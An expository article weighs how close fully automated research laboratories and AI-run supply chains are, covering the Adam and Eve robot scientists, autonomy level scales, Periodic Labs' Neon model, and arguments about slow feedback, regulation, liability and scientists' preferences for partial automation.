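# Fully automated research laboratories and AI-managed supply chains: how close current automation is

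## What it means to automate a laboratory or a supply chain

Laboratory automation is the use of machines to carry out scientific experiments. Supply chain automation is the use of machines to order, make, store and move goods. Neither is new. R&D World traces the first automated laboratory system to a blood analyser of the 1950s, and the standard mathematical rules for restocking are older than modern machine learning. Newer software also makes some of the choices, such as which experiment to run next or which supplier to buy from. If machines made all the choices and did all the physical work, they could take an idea from a question to a tested result to a product delivered to a customer. Judging how far off that is requires knowing what the work consists of and which parts people and machines do today.

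### The steps of research and of supply

Research begins with choosing a problem. Suppose a chemist wants a battery that charges faster. She forms a hypothesis, perhaps that a different salt in the electrolyte (the liquid that carries charge between the electrodes) would help, and designs an experiment that could prove her wrong. She prepares the materials by weighing powders, mixing solutions and assembling test cells. Then she runs the experiment, measures how the cells perform, interprets the results and decides what to do next. *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories* (Tobias and Wahab, 2025) describes the scientific method as a cycle because that decision leads to a new hypothesis or design.

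Practical work, rather than reasoning, can be the slow part of the cycle. In *Autonomous laboratories for accelerated materials discovery*, Hung, Yager and colleagues (2024) asked materials researchers which step held their work back, and the answers included making battery cells, setting up instruments and getting hardware and software to work together.

Running a supply chain involves forecasting demand, ordering stock to meet it, choosing suppliers (sourcing), and producing, storing and transporting goods. The trade association ASCM, in *The SCOR Digital Standard*, groups the work into seven processes: Orchestrate, Plan, Order, Source, Transform, Fulfill and Return. "Order" here means the customer's purchase, "Source" includes the firm's own purchasing, and "Transform" covers maintenance and repair as well as production. Firms must also handle exceptions, such as a factory fire, a container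 that arrives half empty or a customer who doubles an order overnight. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) places exception management among the coordinating tasks, which give a software agent (a program that pursues a goal by taking actions itself) the most influence over the whole system once a firm hands them over.

One supply decision can combine several of these steps. *STOCKTAKE* (2026), a simulated test for AI agents, starts each agent with 80 units in stock and demand of roughly 20 a week, which drifts. Every week the agent decides how many units to order, from 0 to 100, whether to ship them through Suez or round the Cape, and which of three suppliers to use. The Cape route is reliable but takes about four weeks. One supplier's reliability is uncertain, and the agent can pay to check it before ordering. The effect of a bad choice may not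 appear until weeks later, when stock runs out.

### Automation and autonomy

Automation means that a machine carries out steps people specified in advance, whereas autonomy means that it chooses its next step from what it has observed, within limits people set. Le Houx (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments*. His example is a robot that changes samples a hundred times a second, which is highly automated but has no autonomy if it follows a fixed sequence. A more everyday example is a liquid-handling robot running a pipetting script, which will move the same volume from well to well ninety-six times, whether or not the first well was empty.

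A 2007 system made cadmium selenide nanoparticles, which are tiny fluorescent crystals, in a reactor on a chip. According to Tobias and Wahab, the software reduced each measured spectrum to a single "dissatisfaction coefficient", and a search algorithm then chose the flow rates and temperature for the next batch to lower that number. A cycle like this, in which one result determines the next experiment without a person choosing it, is called a closed loop.

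The reorder rule is the classic form of supply chain automation. *Assured autonomy* (2025) gives the (s,S) policy as one of the practical rules that came out of inventory theory. Under this policy, a shop orders only when its stock x has fallen to s or below, and it then orders S − x units. With s at 20 and S at 100, a stock of 18 triggers an order for 82. By contrast, *Flowr* (2026) describes an agent for supermarket chains that compares alternative suppliers on quality history, delivery reliability and price, and drafts the purchase order itself.

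The border is less sharp than these examples suggest. A reorder rule also responds to data, and a search algorithm is also a rule that people wrote. *Will bots take over the supply chain?* (Xu, Mak and Brintrup, 2021) puts the border at learning, so that an agent that learns can move beyond automation. Another test is whether the designers could have listed the system's choices beforehand. A manager can list the order for every possible stock level, but the chemists behind the nanoparticle system could not in practice have listed its mixtures, because those depended on measurements that nobody had made yet.

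Autonomy is also separate from permission. Trumpler and colleagues use "authority" for the decisions an agent may make, and "autonomy" for how independently it makes them. The agent in *Flowr* picks the supplier, but a person reviews and approves the order. According to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), the procurement systems that firms use include approval layers, cost-verification databases, escalation procedures and points where a human must sign off. A description of the agent alone would omit these.

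### Adam and Eve

Two robots that Ross King and his colleagues built at Aberystwyth University in Wales strongly influenced the idea of a machine that does research by itself.

The first, Adam, studied yeast genetics. Biologists knew that certain reactions in yeast must involve enzymes, but they had not found the genes for some of these enzymes, called "orphan" enzymes. Adam's software looked up genes that code for the same enzyme in other organisms, searched the yeast genome for similar sequences, and hypothesized that each match coded for the enzyme in yeast. It then used a logical model of yeast metabolism to derive a test. If the hypothesis was right, a strain without the gene should respond differently from normal yeast to certain added nutrients. Robots took the strains from a freezer, grew them in small wells and measured their growth at least every half hour. Statistical software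 then compared the growth curves.

King, Rowland and colleagues (2009) report in *The Automation of Science* that Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 orphan enzymes. The results supported twelve hypotheses that had no earlier evidence, at the usual 5% significance threshold. The researchers checked three of Adam's conclusions by hand, using purified proteins, and confirmed all three. Earlier literature already supported six other hypotheses, which Adam had treated as open questions because its database was incomplete. One conclusion was probably wrong. Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010) explain in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* that the gene has a known role in regulating metabolism that could produce the same growth pattern, and that Adam's model left out that kind of regulation.

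Adam's cycles of simple experiments needed no human thought once the system was in place, but setting it up took a good deal. Adam needed a model covering about 1,200 genes and 800 metabolites, which its builders corrected by hand where they noticed conflicts. Two biologists helped to construct the model and also designed the growth media and conditions, according to the University of Cambridge. A technician added supplies and removed waste. King, Rowland and colleagues call the hardware and software "brittle". Adam could run alone for a few days, but they advised keeping a technician nearby.

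Eve, which looked for drugs, was designed to work in three stages (Williams, Bilsland and colleagues, 2015, *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs*). First, it runs a random part of its compound library through an assay, a test of whether a compound is likely to work against the disease. Second, it retests the promising compounds at several doses. Third, it fits a statistical model that predicts a compound's activity from its chemical structure. It then picks more compounds by combining high predicted activity with high uncertainty, tests them and fits the model again.

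Eve's best-known result is that TNP-470, a compound previously investigated as a cancer drug, blocks an enzyme of a malaria parasite. That finding came from Eve's first two stages, ordinary screening and retesting, without the learning loop. Williams and colleagues ran the loop physically for three rounds of 96 compounds, but they assessed its economic value by simulation, using results they had already recorded. People engineered the yeast cells for each assay, which took one person about a month. They also defined the modelling problem, kept the machine supplied and started some programs by hand between steps.

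### Four classes and six levels

King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, sorts later systems into four classes. An AI scientific assistant supports particular activities, such as literature search or data analysis, under close human direction. An agentic scientific system plans and runs many-step research on a computer and need not act in the physical world. A self-driving laboratory selects, executes and analyses physical experiments in a closed loop within a defined domain. An AI scientist also forms hypotheses and revises them in light of the results. King classes the program called The AI Scientist, which does machine-learning research and writes up the papers, as an agentic system despite its name.

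King traces AI scientists back to Adam, because it worked from explicit hypotheses, and self-driving laboratories back to Eve, because it searched a space of compounds. He built both, so he is not a neutral judge, but *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories*, a review of the field, also treats Adam and Eve as the template for later systems. Tobias and Wahab trace self-driving systems back further, to one from 1982 that adjusted its own solvents to separate chemical mixtures better.

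Several researchers have borrowed the car industry's levels of driving automation, which run from 0 to 5, to describe how much a system does alone, as distinct from what kind of work it does. On the scale proposed by Hung and colleagues, L0 is a laboratory without automation and L5 is a fully autonomous one. The scale covers five kinds of work: physically running the experiment, analysing data with standard algorithms, interpreting the data with knowledge of the field, deciding the next step, and passing information between all of these. Up to L2, machines assist while people interpret and decide. From L3, machines also interpret and decide, and people step in only when necessary. In 2024 Hung and colleagues placed most laboratories focused on faster discovery between L0 and L2, with a few entering L3. Only about a quarter of the researchers they surveyed were comfortable with automating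 everything.

King uses the same six numbers for scientific autonomy in general, and his version spells out what remains for people to do.

| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Calculations and searches on request | Form the question, hypotheses, experiments and conclusions |
| 1 | One bounded task, such as analysing a data set | Define the task, supply the inputs, interpret the result |
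| 2 | Several linked tasks, sometimes including proposals for experiments | Select, approve and carry information between steps |
| 3 | Selects and runs experiments and updates a model in a closed loop | Set the objective, the available actions and the limits |
| 4 | Forms its own sub-questions and hypotheses within a broad field | Set high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points |
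| 5 | Identifies important problems and invents new concepts and methods | Nothing within the discovery process |

### Why one number misleads

Hung and colleagues discuss a project that searched for better ways to charge and discharge batteries. Software analysed the data, interpreted them and chose what to try next, which meets the standard for L3. But they rate the project L2 because people had to place the cells in the test equipment, start and stop the runs, and decide when the experiment was complete. Software did most of the thinking and people did most of the handling, though someone who heard only "L2" would probably guess the opposite.

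Tobias and Wahab describe a scale that rates a laboratory's hardware and software separately, then combines the ratings into one overall level. That level can hide large differences. A laboratory where people do every experiment by hand, following instructions from software that learns from cycle to cycle, is rated Level 2. So is a laboratory where robots run a whole workflow and people choose every experiment. The two would need quite different changes to reach Level 3. Another framework, reported by R&D World, rates method, analysis and hypothesis separately and gives no overall level, so a laboratory can be at level three for analysis and level one for hypotheses.

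The same machine can also have different levels on different scales. Tobias and Wahab place A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that makes inorganic powders, at Level 4 and hold that nobody has reached Level 5, while Le Houx gives A-Lab as an example of Level 5. A high level also doesn't imply good work. King points out that a Level 3 system may make an important discovery while a Level 5 system produces trivial or incorrect results. Supply agents seem to be similar. Trumpler and colleagues found only a weak link between an agent's autonomy and the costs at its stage of a simulated supply chain.

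### The end-to-end standard

Even the highest levels of these scales leave work to people. The Level 5 laboratory that Tobias and Wahab describe still relies on humans to maintain and restock it. King's Level 5 covers only the process of discovery. On the scale that Trumpler and colleagues adapt for software agents, a human owns the goal at every level.

End-to-end automated innovation is a stricter standard, which requires machines to carry out every step from choosing a problem to delivering a working product, including repairs and supplies. Adam and Eve fell far short of it. Adam produced findings about yeast genes, and Eve produced a compound that other people would still have had to turn into a malaria treatment.

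Under a standard this strict, human intervention includes any physical or mental work a person does between setting the goal and receiving the result. The month of engineering behind one of Eve's assays counts, as does a technician's trip to empty Adam's waste or a buyer's click to approve an order. An assessment of any system should therefore cover what it did, who helped, and what it could not do. The last needs separate attention because a list of helpers omits any step that nobody attempted. For instance, nobody helped Eve synthesise new compounds, because it had no equipment for synthesis and its builders had it choose from compounds already in the library.

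## The case that end-to-end automation is close

The case for expecting full automation soon starts from the parts. No machine does the whole of research today, but on this view machines can already do each part of it, and joining the parts is ordinary engineering. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. Machines can already carry out each component of research.
2. What remains is integration, which is an engineering problem.
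3. AI models are now capable enough to do much of that engineering.
4. Laboratories connected to the models produce data, including records of failed experiments, that make the models better.

If all four claims hold, progress should also speed up, because each connected laboratory would help train the models that run the next one. King defends the claims about components and integration in his August 2026 survey. Periodic Labs, a company in Menlo Park, California, has built its business on the claim about data.

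### Joining the parts

King says machines can automate the individual components of science, but "the problem is integration." In his account, language models search the literature and propose hypotheses, and formal reasoning software works out what each hypothesis implies. Active learning methods then select the experiment likely to teach the most. Robots carry it out, and software agents analyse the results and revise the plan. He judges that robots can now perform most routine operations in chemistry and biology laboratories, including pipetting, centrifuging and growing cells.

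He also thinks science suits AI unusually well. Scientific problems are narrow, so a system can work on them without understanding much of the wider world. Observations of nature can be noisy, but they aren't deliberately misleading, as a rival's actions in business or war may be.

Integration means getting machines from different makers to work together. A laboratory built from five instruments may need five software interfaces, and replacing one instrument can mean rewriting the whole workflow. King compares the solution to a compiler, which turns human-readable code into instructions a computer can run. The system turns a scientific aim into an experimental design, then a formal protocol, then an equipment schedule, then commands for each device. It must also record what physically happened, because a robot set to dispense 100 microlitres may dispense less if its tip is blocked. Parts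 of such a system exist. PyLabRobot gives programmers one interface to liquid-handling robots from several manufacturers, and a program called IvoryOS has coordinated six different self-driving laboratories.

Capable models could build more of these connections themselves. King describes a 2026 system, Autonomous Chemputer Reaction Agents, that reads a chemical procedure in a published paper and translates it into XDL, a formal language for synthesis. It finds operations the hardware does not support, revises the code and sends the protocol to a machine, which runs the reaction and analyses the product. Models are also used in daily laboratory work. Ginkgo Bioworks' automated laboratory has run experiments designed by OpenAI's GPT-5. Reshma Shetty, a co-founder of the company, says in *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (Riddle, 2026) that the "really wild moment"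 was first seeing a notebook entry the model had written. Optimists can add that AI systems already do part of the research that improves AI, which involves no hardware to connect.

Still, a system can work badly even when each of its parts works fairly well. Suppose a research cycle has ten steps, each of which succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others. All ten succeed in only about 60% of cycles (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the figure is about 90%. Engineers do make improvements of that kind, so this arithmetic doesn't refute the optimists. But demonstrating each component separately provides little evidence of how long the whole system could run unattended.

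The claim that every component exists is more doubtful. King himself writes that present systems choose from a small set of experiments defined by people, and that little research has addressed how a machine could invent a new kind. Adam could choose which yeast strain to grow in which nutrients, but it could not have decided that growth was the wrong thing to measure and devised another test. Inventing experiments is an important part of research, and if machines can't do it, connecting the existing components won't give them that ability. The claim seems safe only for research that uses known kinds of experiments.

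### "Ahead of schedule"

King measures progress against the Nobel Turing Challenge, which aims to develop AI systems that can automate Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050. He believes progress is ahead of schedule.

He sets a demanding standard. The system would have to make important new discoveries on more than one problem, supplying the decisive idea itself each time. Others would have to replicate the results independently, and a complete log would have to show which decisions people made. Many current claims of autonomy would fail because they come with no such log.

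How soon this would lead to full automation is unclear. The milestones in King's roadmap, such as laboratories that diagnose and recover from their own failed experiments, have no dates, so nobody can use them to check whether the field is early or late. "Ahead of schedule" for 2050 could mean 2030 or 2045. The goal also covers only discovery, so a system could meet it while technicians restocked its shelves and a company spent ten years turning the discovery into a product. King expects the strongest research systems to keep combining people and machines for some time. His forecast is therefore much better support for the view that machines will make major discoveries before mid-century than for the view that people will soon be unnecessary.

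### Experiments as training data

The founders of Periodic Labs give a different reason to expect rapid progress, which is that AI models need a new source of data to keep improving. According to Datamation's *Periodic Labs Powers Up for 'Scientific AI Advances'* (2025), they started from the view that the internet holds only about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text, which leading models have already been trained on. Liam Fedus, who helped to create ChatGPT and later led post-training at OpenAI (the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable one), founded the company in 2025 with Ekin Dogus Cubuk. Cubuk had spent years developing machine-learning and simulation tools for solids such as glasses and battery materials, according to Physics Today's *Ekin Dogus Cubuk runs a startup to accelerate physics R&D using AI* (2026). At its launch, the company promised an AI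 scientist that would run its own experiments.

Fedus developed the argument in an October 2026 podcast interview, which 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026) covers in detail. He said AI became good at programming early because a programming agent can run its code, see whether it passes the tests and try again, which gives it a reliable signal of success. Mathematics has a similar advantage. Days before the interview appeared, OpenAI had released 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model, some with proofs that a computer can check. But a proof checker can't show whether a new alloy will crack at high temperature, so a person or a machine has to make the alloy and heat it.

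Fedus thinks published papers are a poor substitute for running experiments. Two groups may perform the same experiment and reach different conclusions. A phrase such as "we synthesised the material" leaves out a great many choices about how it was done. Papers also almost never report failures. Suppose twenty papers report making a compound at 900 °C and none mentions 700 °C. Without at least one recorded failure at 700 °C, a model trained on those papers has no way to distinguish a temperature that doesn't work from one that nobody tried.

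As an extreme case, Fedus imagines a superintelligent system that has absorbed all human knowledge. It could discard inconsistent claims, run simulations and arrive at several hypotheses about the world, but he argues that it could not narrow them down without experiments. He said much the same in an earlier interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Training an AI Scientist with Feedback from Reality*, saying that science "is driven against experiment in the real world."

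Periodic Labs combines a language model for reasoning, physics simulations that predict which materials are stable, and a laboratory that makes and tests many samples. The system predicts what to make and how to make it, identifies what it made, then uses the result to correct its predictions and repeats the cycle. The founders chose to work on materials partly because experiments there are fairly quick and good simulators already exist. Contrary Research's *Periodic Labs*, an investor's profile, also attributes the timing to robots that can now mix, grind and analyse powders cheaply and repeatably enough to do it in bulk. The profile concludes that this removes the human bottleneck from "some kinds" of research, a narrower claim than end-to-end automation.

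The argument makes a strong case that a model needs experiments, but a weaker one that those experiments should run without people. Fedus stresses that data are of little use without a record of the hypothesis, how the experiment went and whether the result counted as a success. To capture this context, the company first asked its scientists to wear cameras around the laboratory, which they disliked, and then moved to voice notes and uploaded notebooks. So at least part of the data's value has come from people explaining what they were doing.

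### What the laboratories have produced

Soon after Periodic Labs set up a small laboratory, its scientists said they could not make sense of so much data and needed help, according to 机器之心. The company's first model, Periodic Neon, released in September 2026, does some of that work by interpreting X-ray diffraction patterns. A crystal scatters X-rays strongly at certain angles, and the pattern of angles identifies the crystal. Samples fresh from a furnace are often mixtures whose patterns overlap, and a specialist may need databases, software and earlier papers to separate them.

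Neon solved 55.3% of 134 difficult problems of this kind, according to 网易's *1300张卡叫板10万卡！前OpenAI副总裁出手，硬核难题击败GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored lower, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached about 40%. Neon cost a little over $4 a problem, compared with more than $7 for Astra. Periodic Labs, which developed Neon, also wrote the benchmark, so its choice of problems could favour the model. Neon still led on another 198 problems from chemical systems that the company had kept out of the training data, though the company acknowledged that these problems were easier.

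Another comparison in 网易 bears more directly on integration. All the models in the main test used scientific tools that Periodic Labs had built. A setup based on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with standard diffraction tools cost about the same per problem but succeeded roughly a quarter as often. That gap is much wider than the one between Neon and Fable 5.1, which suggests that much of the performance comes from how well a model is connected to its instruments and software, as King's argument would predict.

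Neon is weaker evidence that laboratory data set off a cycle of improvement. It was specially trained for diffraction and compared with general models, so it might have won wherever its data came from. A cleaner test would be to train two copies of the same model, one with the failed experiments and one without, and compare the experiments they chose next. Reading diffraction patterns is also only one step towards making the superconductors (materials that carry electricity without resistance), magnets and semiconductors that Periodic Labs has named as its first targets, and Neon still fails nearly half the time on the hardest problems.

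Google DeepMind announced that it would open an automated materials laboratory in the UK in 2026 (Hassabis, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025, *Strengthening our partnership with the UK government to support prosperity and security*). Its Gemini models would direct robots to make and measure hundreds of materials a day, and a team of researchers would oversee the work. At 300 a day, the laboratory would process more than 100,000 samples a year. This is a throughput target, though, and a laboratory could reach it without finding anything useful. Lila Sciences, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, has also set out to build laboratories that AI models direct.

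Plans like these show that people with money and experience believe the argument. They can't show that it is right.

### Why supply chains might come first

A similar argument applies to supply chains, and is in some ways stronger. Orders, stock levels and delivery routes are already recorded in a firm's computers, so an agent can place an order without a robot arm. The decisions are also frequent. A retailer that reorders 10,000 products every week makes 520,000 such decisions a year. The result of each decision can be measured in money. If storing an unsold item costs £1 a week and missing a sale costs £10, then finishing the week with 30 items left over costs £30, and running out with five customers still waiting costs £50. A lower total cost means better performance, so an agent's results are easy to judge.

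The agent can also practise by taking last year's demand, trying a different order for each week and calculating what would have happened. A chemist, by contrast, has to go back to the furnace to rerun a failed synthesis at another temperature. If plentiful feedback made AI good at programming, as Fedus argues, ordering stock looks like one of the next tasks it should master.

The feedback has gaps, however. A shop's records show what it sold but not what customers would have bought if the shelf hadn't been empty, much as the literature leaves out failed experiments. The costs of a decision can also arrive weeks later or fall on another firm. A retailer that orders extra to protect itself may keep its own costs low while contributing to the bullwhip effect, in which swings in orders grow as they pass up the chain from customers to factories. (Researchers often study this with the Beer Game,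 a simulation in which each player runs one stage of a supply chain.) King's point about the honesty of nature doesn't apply to suppliers, since a supplier may promise a delivery date that it knows it will miss.

An agent that became expert at ordering stock would still automate only the decisions in a supply chain. Much of the cost and delay comes from the factories, warehouses and lorries that make, store and move the goods.

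### Claims that evidence can test

Much of the optimists' case depends on whether machines can handle unfamiliar experiments. If a laboratory can run only the experiments its designers foresaw, engineers will have to adapt it for each new line of research, and integration will never be finished. The useful evidence is how a system performs with equipment, materials or procedures that nobody prepared it for.

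The case also requires machines to recognise true results. A laboratory that mistakes a known compound for a new one will add the mistake to its training data, and further training will make its model worse instead of better. To check whether machines can recognise true results, other people or other methods need to re-examine the reported discoveries.

Supply chain agents must make good decisions reliably, even when a port closes. Their worst unsupervised decisions are a better test of this than their average savings, because a single order for 10,000 units instead of 100 could wipe out a year of savings.

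## The case that people will long remain necessary

Sceptics of full automation make two claims when they say people will remain necessary, and often don't separate them. The first is that machines would do worse research, or run a worse supply chain, without people. One can test this by taking people out of a process and seeing whether the results get worse. The second is that scientists, firms and governments will keep people involved even where machines could manage alone. Evidence for this has to come from surveys, laws and budgets.

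### Slow and uncertain feedback

One argument starts from Fedus's contrast between mathematics, where software can check an answer at once, and physical experiments. Marinka Zitnik of Harvard Medical School and four co-authors apply it to biology in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026). When software can check answers quickly, a system can generate and score huge numbers of candidates, and this method has improved bounds on mathematical problems open for decades. Biological tests are slow and expensive, and their results are only partly informative.

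Uncertain results can delay research as much as slow experiments do. Suppose that one candidate drug in a hundred works, and that an assay comes out positive for 80% of the drugs that work and 20% of those that don't. After one positive result, a candidate still has only about a 4% chance of working. It needs five independent positive results in a row to get above 90%, which takes ten weeks if each assay takes two. In that time, a program that checks one mathematical construction a second could conclusively check about six million. Laboratories can test many compounds in parallel, but they still have to wait for the results of one round before using them to plan the next.

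Fedus sees slow feedback as a reason for AI companies to build laboratories. Zitnik and her co-authors are more cautious. They describe the full loop, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, as still often anecdotal, although laboratories have confirmed findings from several AI systems. To close the loop, a system would have to reason about a problem for days or months, check its hypotheses with computational tools and with experiments in laboratories and clinics, and learn from sparse, late and noisy feedback. Learning from such feedback means working out which of its many earlier decisions led to a result.

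Some who argue this envisage research in which the AI continually reviews hypotheses against the accumulating results and keeps a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it, while scientists choose which experiments to pursue.

A badly chosen experiment can waste months when feedback is slow, but that doesn't explain why a person should choose it. A human biologist waits as long for the assay as a machine does, so people have an advantage only if they learn more from a few results or choose better tests. Eve's software was already choosing compounds for physical tests in 2015. The scientist's role may also be partly a preference. *Empowering Biomedical Discovery with AI Agents* (2024), an earlier paper from Zitnik's group, presented agents as a way to combine human creativity with machine analysis, not to take people out of discovery.

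Still, slow feedback does seem to have held machines back. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientists, found only nine systems that closed the discovery loop. Seven relied on a check that a computer could run, and another was supported only by its developers' claim. Physical experiments had externally validated the loop of only one system, CAMEO, which was built in 2020 to optimise materials.

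Optimists can point to a newer result. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) reports that researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden have added large language models and automated reasoning to Eve. The resulting system, which studies yeast, can identify questions, recommend experiments and evaluate the outcomes. It has made new discoveries with minimal human intervention.

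The other result concerns aptamers, short strands of DNA that bind to a chosen target. In *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026), AI agents guided several rounds of real experiments. A test against several targets then showed that the candidates had lost their specificity. The agents used the raw sequencing data to trace the fault to patterns that bind to many things, and they switched to other structural families. Sceptics expect that people will still be needed to diagnose failed experiments and change course, as the agents did here.

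Both results come from areas of biology where experiments are quick. Yeast can grow overnight, and a laboratory can make and read short strands of DNA without growing any cells. Neither result shows how an agent would handle a treatment whose effects take two years to appear.

Simulation might reduce the number of physical tests. *Towards World Models in Biomedical Research* (2026) proposes models that predict how a biological system will respond to an intervention, so that an agent could compare treatments or protocols before anyone tries them. But these models would have to learn from the same sparse and delayed results, and they would probably be least reliable for mechanisms that nobody has studied.

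How long the problem lasts may depend on whether there is a clear standard of success. A drug trial has one, so even a slow trial eventually produces an answer. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) distinguishes this from open-ended research, where a new concept may look useless by every current measure and prove valuable years later. Waiting for the result of a known test doesn't solve that problem. People have no reliable test for such concepts either, although some have survived in science because a few stubborn researchers liked them.

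### Organisations, rules and liability

Even a machine that could do all the work might not be used until people allow it. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University and Sayash Kapoor developed this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They divide technological change into invention, innovation (turning an invention into products) and diffusion (the spread of those products through the economy). In May 2026, they listed some of the things that slow this process: firms have to build products, change how their staff work and deal with regulation.

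Before a laboratory can use a model that plans chemical syntheses, somebody has to turn the model into a product that controls the instruments chemists own. The laboratory then has to buy it, retrain its staff, change how it checks results and satisfy its safety officer. A better model may speed up the engineering, but it does little to shorten the safety officer's review. Similarly, a firm that wants an agent to sign supply contracts must first decide who is responsible for a bad one.

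In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, their most recent statement, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit the transformation more than progress in AI does. Their example is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They then ask what prevents more testing by computer and how regulators could work differently, and they criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed. Their argument therefore implies a delay whose length depends partly on reforms that governments could make.

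Liability is a more specific obstacle. Tobias and Wahab note that no legal system holds machines liable for damage, and they want people who understand an autonomous experiment to be accountable for it. Those people would review and approve every plan and all the code, the system could not alter either afterwards, and a supervisor could stop the run at any point. Approving every plan in advance is difficult in a closed loop, because nobody can list its experiments beforehand. A person must either approve every cycle, which breaks the loop, or approve a range of experiments and trust the software within it.

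Patent law gives firms another reason to keep a person involved, because the major patent offices accept only human inventors. The American office refused Stephen Thaler's applications for a flashlight and a container lid, which named his AI system DABUS as the inventor, and two courts upheld the refusal. An Australian court sided with Thaler in 2021, but the decision was reversed the following year. Tobias and Wahab did not see how anyone could patent an invention from a self-driving laboratory that had run alone for weeks after a person set its goal and limits. A company that removed the last human contribution might therefore be able to protect a discovery only by keeping it secret. Legislators could change these rules without any advance in robotics, and people would then no longer be necessary for this reason.

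The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, replies that the whole disagreement is about whether AI can learn to do everything people do, and has heard no good reason why it couldn't. A company can pay people to let it record them at a task and then train a model on the recordings, and large sums are going into robots for physical work. This is a fair answer to anyone who claims that a particular task is beyond machines. It would also weaken part of the diffusion argument, since an AI that could do a manager's job could help to reorganise the firm. But such an AI wouldn't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for two years, or settle who pays if one of them is harmed.

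New companies also have less to reorganise. Periodic Labs could plan its laboratory around AI from the beginning, whereas an old chemical firm has buildings, habits and a workforce to adapt. A single fully automated laboratory could appear long before most laboratories adopted the technology, and this wouldn't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Their argument is stronger for end-to-end innovation, because even the newest company needs regulators to approve its product and customers to accept it.

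In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk to machine-learning researchers in July, Narayanan said the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by AI that improves itself by automating AI research. He takes that possibility seriously, but doubts that any milestone inside a company's laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work.

### Partial automation by choice

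Some scientists would rather automate only part of their work. Hung and colleagues surveyed 102 materials researchers in spring 2023. Of the experimentalists who named the slowest step in their laboratory, 64% wanted to automate it. But when asked which tasks they would not want to automate, only 26% of the 54 who answered (about 14 people) were comfortable with automating the whole workflow. Hung and colleagues recruited participants by email and social media, and they warn that this may have biased the results.

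The two percentages are compatible, because a chemist may be happy to let a robot assemble her battery cells and still want to interpret the data herself. The tasks respondents most wanted to keep were forming hypotheses and setting objectives, designing experiments, interpreting data, and adjusting complicated experiments while they ran. Respondents thought these tasks required flexibility, creativity and knowledge of the field.

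The respondents' comments mix claims that people are needed with preferences for keeping them involved. One wrote, "I do not think robots can do this," which could stop being true as robots improve. Another wrote, "we need to learn insights." That need would remain even with better machines, because the respondent wanted people to understand the result as well as obtain it. Some respondents enjoyed doing experiments that a machine could have done.

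Partial automation can also be the more practical choice. Automating the slowest step may require a new instrument that has to be calibrated against existing standards, and this can take more time than it saves. Preparing materials is often easy for a person and hard for a robot. Commercial workstations that combine many steps are reliable but hard to rearrange, so laboratories whose experiments keep changing often prefer a robot arm with interchangeable units. In one project that Hung and colleagues describe, researchers made a new oxide that AI had predicted. They heavily automated the computation but automated very little of the laboratory work apart from one X-ray instrument.

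Respondents even preferred not to automate tasks they considered unsafe, which surprised Hung and colleagues. People and robots usually share a room, and a robot that doesn't recognise a spill or a leak can endanger anyone nearby. Automation also doesn't always remove the boring work, since many students may find looking after a robot at least as dull as doing the chemistry.

Survey respondents who called themselves experts in laboratory automation had no concerns about trusting it, while non-experts wanted some way to check its results without relying on it. Experience may make people more confident, or people who distrust robots may not become experts in them. The survey predates most of the AI agents that now plan experiments, so respondents' views of what machines can't do may have changed, though their wish to learn from their own work is less likely to have changed.

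Tobias and Wahab describe a similar division of labour. They judge that the most capable self-driving laboratories automate nearly the whole scientific method, from generating hypotheses to revising them after the results. MicroCycle, a system at the drug company Novartis, makes new compounds, purifies and tests them, and chooses which to make next. But people still supply the initial hypotheses, goals and plans. Tobias and Wahab expect that, for the foreseeable future, scientists will also develop the research questions, write and review papers, apply for funding, and get to know the people who control it. King told them that for about ten years self-driving laboratories were more likely to raise scientists' productivity than to replace scientists.

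Part of that list already looks dated. Programs such as The AI Scientist write papers, and the Chalmers system identifies its own questions within yeast biology. Tobias and Wahab themselves think AI can pose original scientific questions. Winning a funder's confidence is different, because the funder decides whose judgement to trust.

Optimists doubt that scientists' preferences will last if full automation is cheaper. In the survey by Hung and colleagues, efficiency was by far the most important reason for automating, and researchers' happiness and safety came last. The empty laboratories King passed on his way home each evening partly inspired him to build a robot scientist. A laboratory loses working hours if it waits until morning for a person to approve the next experiment, and a funder may not care that the staff like making that decision. Human involvement might also limit what machines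 discover. *The future of fundamental science led by generative closed-loop artificial intelligence* argues that the human bias in how science represents knowledge is a persistent bottleneck, and envisages systems that find new laws or representations of nature on their own.

Developers' design choices are weak evidence of whether research needs people. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* explains that Google designed Co-Scientist, which proposes biomedical hypotheses, to collaborate with scientists. It takes their feedback and refines its output with them, but this doesn't show how well it would do alone. *OpenScientist*, an evaluation of another biomedical system, comes closer to showing that people are needed. The system was prone to partial validation under adversarial conditions, and the evaluators concluded that experts still had to oversee its work, especially its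 explanations of mechanisms and its claims about causes.

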